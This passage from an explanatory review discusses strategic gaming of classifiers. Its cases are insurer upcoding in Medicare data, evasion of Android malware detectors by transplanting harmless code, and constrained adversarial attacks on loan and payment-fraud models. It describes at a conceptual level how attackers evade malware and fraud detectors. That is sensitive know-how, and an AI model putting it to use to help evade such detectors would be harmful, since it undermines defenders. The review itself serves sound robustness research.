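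All of this depends on correctly sorting features into manipulable and improvable ones, and Chen and colleagues take that sorting as given. They draw a causal graph only for a simulated dataset. On that dataset, mistaking one manipulable feature for an improvable one raised their classifier's error after manipulation from 20.6% to 25.3%.

### Who games a payment formula

The US government pays contracted health insurers more for patients with certain diagnoses, so an insurer gains by illegally reporting diagnoses that patients don't have. According to *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024), this "upcoding" costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. The recorded diagnosis is an effect of the illness, and the insurer can set it without changing the illness. Reporting a false diagnosis may also require the insurer to perform or invent procedures that justify it.

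Auditors can't identify gaming just by finding the insurers that report the most illness, because some insurers have sicker patients. Chang and colleagues give each insurer a deterrence parameter λ, which is low for those most willing to game. In their example, an insurer with λ = 10 reports that 10% of its patients have a condition when the true rate is 5%. Another, with λ = 30, reports about 14% when the true rate is 12%. The first insurer reports twice its true rate, but its reported rate is still lower than the second's.

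They proved that such data can't reveal λ itself, since nobody observes the true rates. But the data can rank insurers if one can estimate what each would have reported for the same patients. This turns the search for gaming into a standard causal problem in which the insurer is the treatment and the reported diagnosis is the outcome. In their causal graph, a patient's characteristics affect both which insurer the patient has and what that insurer reports, so the method has to adjust for those characteristics.

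In simulations with 20 agents and large differences between their patients, seven audits guided by the best causal method caught an average of 86% of the five worst offenders. A detector that looks for unusual records caught 52%. When the agents had similar patients, the causal method lost its advantage.

Chang and colleagues had no access to insurers' claims for a test on real data, so they used data on 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, and treated each state as an agent that might over-report diabetes. States ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, consistent with earlier research on upcoding. The correlations were weak, with the strongest at 0.29 (p = 0.036). The researchers also compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, of which about five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

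The method also attributes every remaining difference between agents to gaming. A state whose doctors test more people for diabetes would find more cases and so appear to be gaming. The study therefore offers a way to choose whom to audit, but its Medicare results don't establish that anyone cheated.

### Malware: what an attacker can add to a program

Malware detectors face attackers who have to deliver a working program. A gradient attack on the detector returns a list of feature values, and there may be no program that has them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and list four things that an attack there must specify:

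- which changes the attacker can make
- which behaviour of the object must stay the same
- what the object needs in order to look genuine to a person who inspects it
- which automatic clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code, the change must survive

Their own attack adds code from harmless apps to an Android app that the detector recognises as malicious. It never removes anything, so the malicious part keeps working. Under the causal definition, the added code is the manipulable cause, and whether the app is malicious is the target.

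Adding code has side effects. To give the app a feature typical of harmless apps, the attacker finds a harmless app that has it and copies the relevant code, along with everything needed to run it. The copied code brings other features with it. Pierazzi and colleagues write the resulting features as

x + δ + η

where x is the original app, δ the intended change and η the side effects. They can't calculate η in advance, because it depends on both programs, so the attacker has to build the app and check.

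Side effects can help or hinder the attacker. Suppose a linear detector flags apps with a score above 0, and a malicious app scores 2.5. If each transplant only lowered the score by 1.5, two would be enough to evade detection. If each also brings in features that add 0.4, two leave the score at 0.3, and the attacker needs a third.

An attack on feature values alone can make a detector look weaker than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack exists only if an attack on the feature values exists under the corresponding constraints. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of values, which is roughly true of pixels in an image file but rarely true of programs.

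A limit on the number of changed features can exclude realistic attacks, because someone who can copy code automatically has little reason to stop after a few features. In tests with about 170,000 apps, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, which spreads its weights evenly so that attackers have to change more features. Producing an evasive app took a few minutes on average.

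Their framework describes attacks with transformations and constraints instead of a causal graph. It still separates what the attacker changes directly from what changes as a consequence, much as Cai and colleagues do when they recompute the effects of an intervention. It also requires the result to look genuine, which the causal definition does not.

### Fraud and credit: which fields an attacker controls

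Attacks on tabular data often ignore such limits. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, found that studies enforced relations between features less often than any other kind of constraint, in 28 cases. Only 13 studies enforced these relations and also limited which features can change and what values each can take.

An attack that ignores the limits can produce impossible records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images was applied to records of network traffic. It assigned values of up to 247,739 to a field for the state of a connection, which can only be one of a few categories. A constrained version of the attack used only real categories and took little extra time.

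In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much limits on what an attacker can change affect a model's estimated robustness. A borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but not the credit bureau's records. Someone making a fraudulent online payment controls the transaction details but not the platform's internal risk scores.

Setting one field can also force another to change. On loans from the Lending Club platform, the monthly instalment follows from the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

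instalment = A·r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332 over 36 months or $222 over 60. An attack that changes the term but not the instalment produces a loan that cannot exist. Zeng and colleagues therefore recalculated the instalment after each step of the attack. On the other datasets, they forced each categorical feature, such as card type, back to a single value.

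The first table shows how well an undefended neural network ranked the bad cases above the good ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Data | No attack | Attack without limits | Consistent records, settable fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loan default) | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payment fraud) | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
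| Sparkov (simulated card fraud) | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |

The second table counts the consistent records for which the attack changed the network's prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Attack without limits | Consistency enforced during the attack | Consistency enforced, settable fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

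On IEEE-CIS, the unrestricted attack makes the network look nearly useless, but an attacker who can change only the settable fields hardly affects it, because the network relies mostly on fields the attacker can't set. On Lending Club, the restricted attack does as much harm as the unrestricted one, because the network relies on fields that borrowers fill in.

A common shortcut is to run an attack without constraints and then discard the impossible records. On Lending Club, this leaves fewer than four successful attacks and makes the network look safe, even though an attacker who follows the constraints from the start can find thousands.

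Restricting the attacker to fewer fields raised the Lending Club count from 2,071 to 2,832, probably because it kept the attack away from fields whose rules the repair step doesn't enforce, so every record came out consistent. The restriction didn't make the attack more powerful, since the less restricted attack changed almost the same number of predictions, about 2,830, but only 73% of them came from consistent records.

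Adversarial training raised the score under the restricted attack on Lending Club from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended network's score with no attack. The attack took only ten steps, and a longer search might find more weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues also caution that their limit on the size of changes is standardised and doesn't reflect what a change would cost a fraudster.

#### What a causal graph would add

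FraudBench has masks and consistency rules but no causal graph, and this omission matters most for loans. The loan amount, the borrower's income and the term probably all affect repayment. Someone who borrows $5,000 instead of $10,000 may really be a safer borrower, so a network that changes its prediction may be right. Zeng and colleagues count every changed prediction as a successful attack, without considering whether the change would affect repayment. They also count predictions that change from repayment to default, although no borrower tries to look like a defaulter. Some of the 2,832 successes may therefore not be errors, and others may be attacks that nobody would attempt. The first objection mostly doesn't apply to payment fraud, because changing the details of a fraudulent payment doesn't make it legitimate.

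A graph would also show side effects that the rules miss. The instalment formula works like a structural equation, with the instalment as the effect. But it takes the interest rate as given, and a lender would probably charge a different rate for a longer loan. Another rule is that an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts. It can detect an impossible record, but it doesn't determine which number should change.

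Lenders also check what applicants tell them. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) limits its attacks to features that borrowers can change. It acknowledges that these attacks don't fully capture what is feasible, what borrowers stand to gain or how institutions verify claims. Stated income is a manipulable cause of the application data if the lender accepts any figure. If the lender gets the figure from the tax office, the applicant can change it only by earning more or by deceiving the tax office too.
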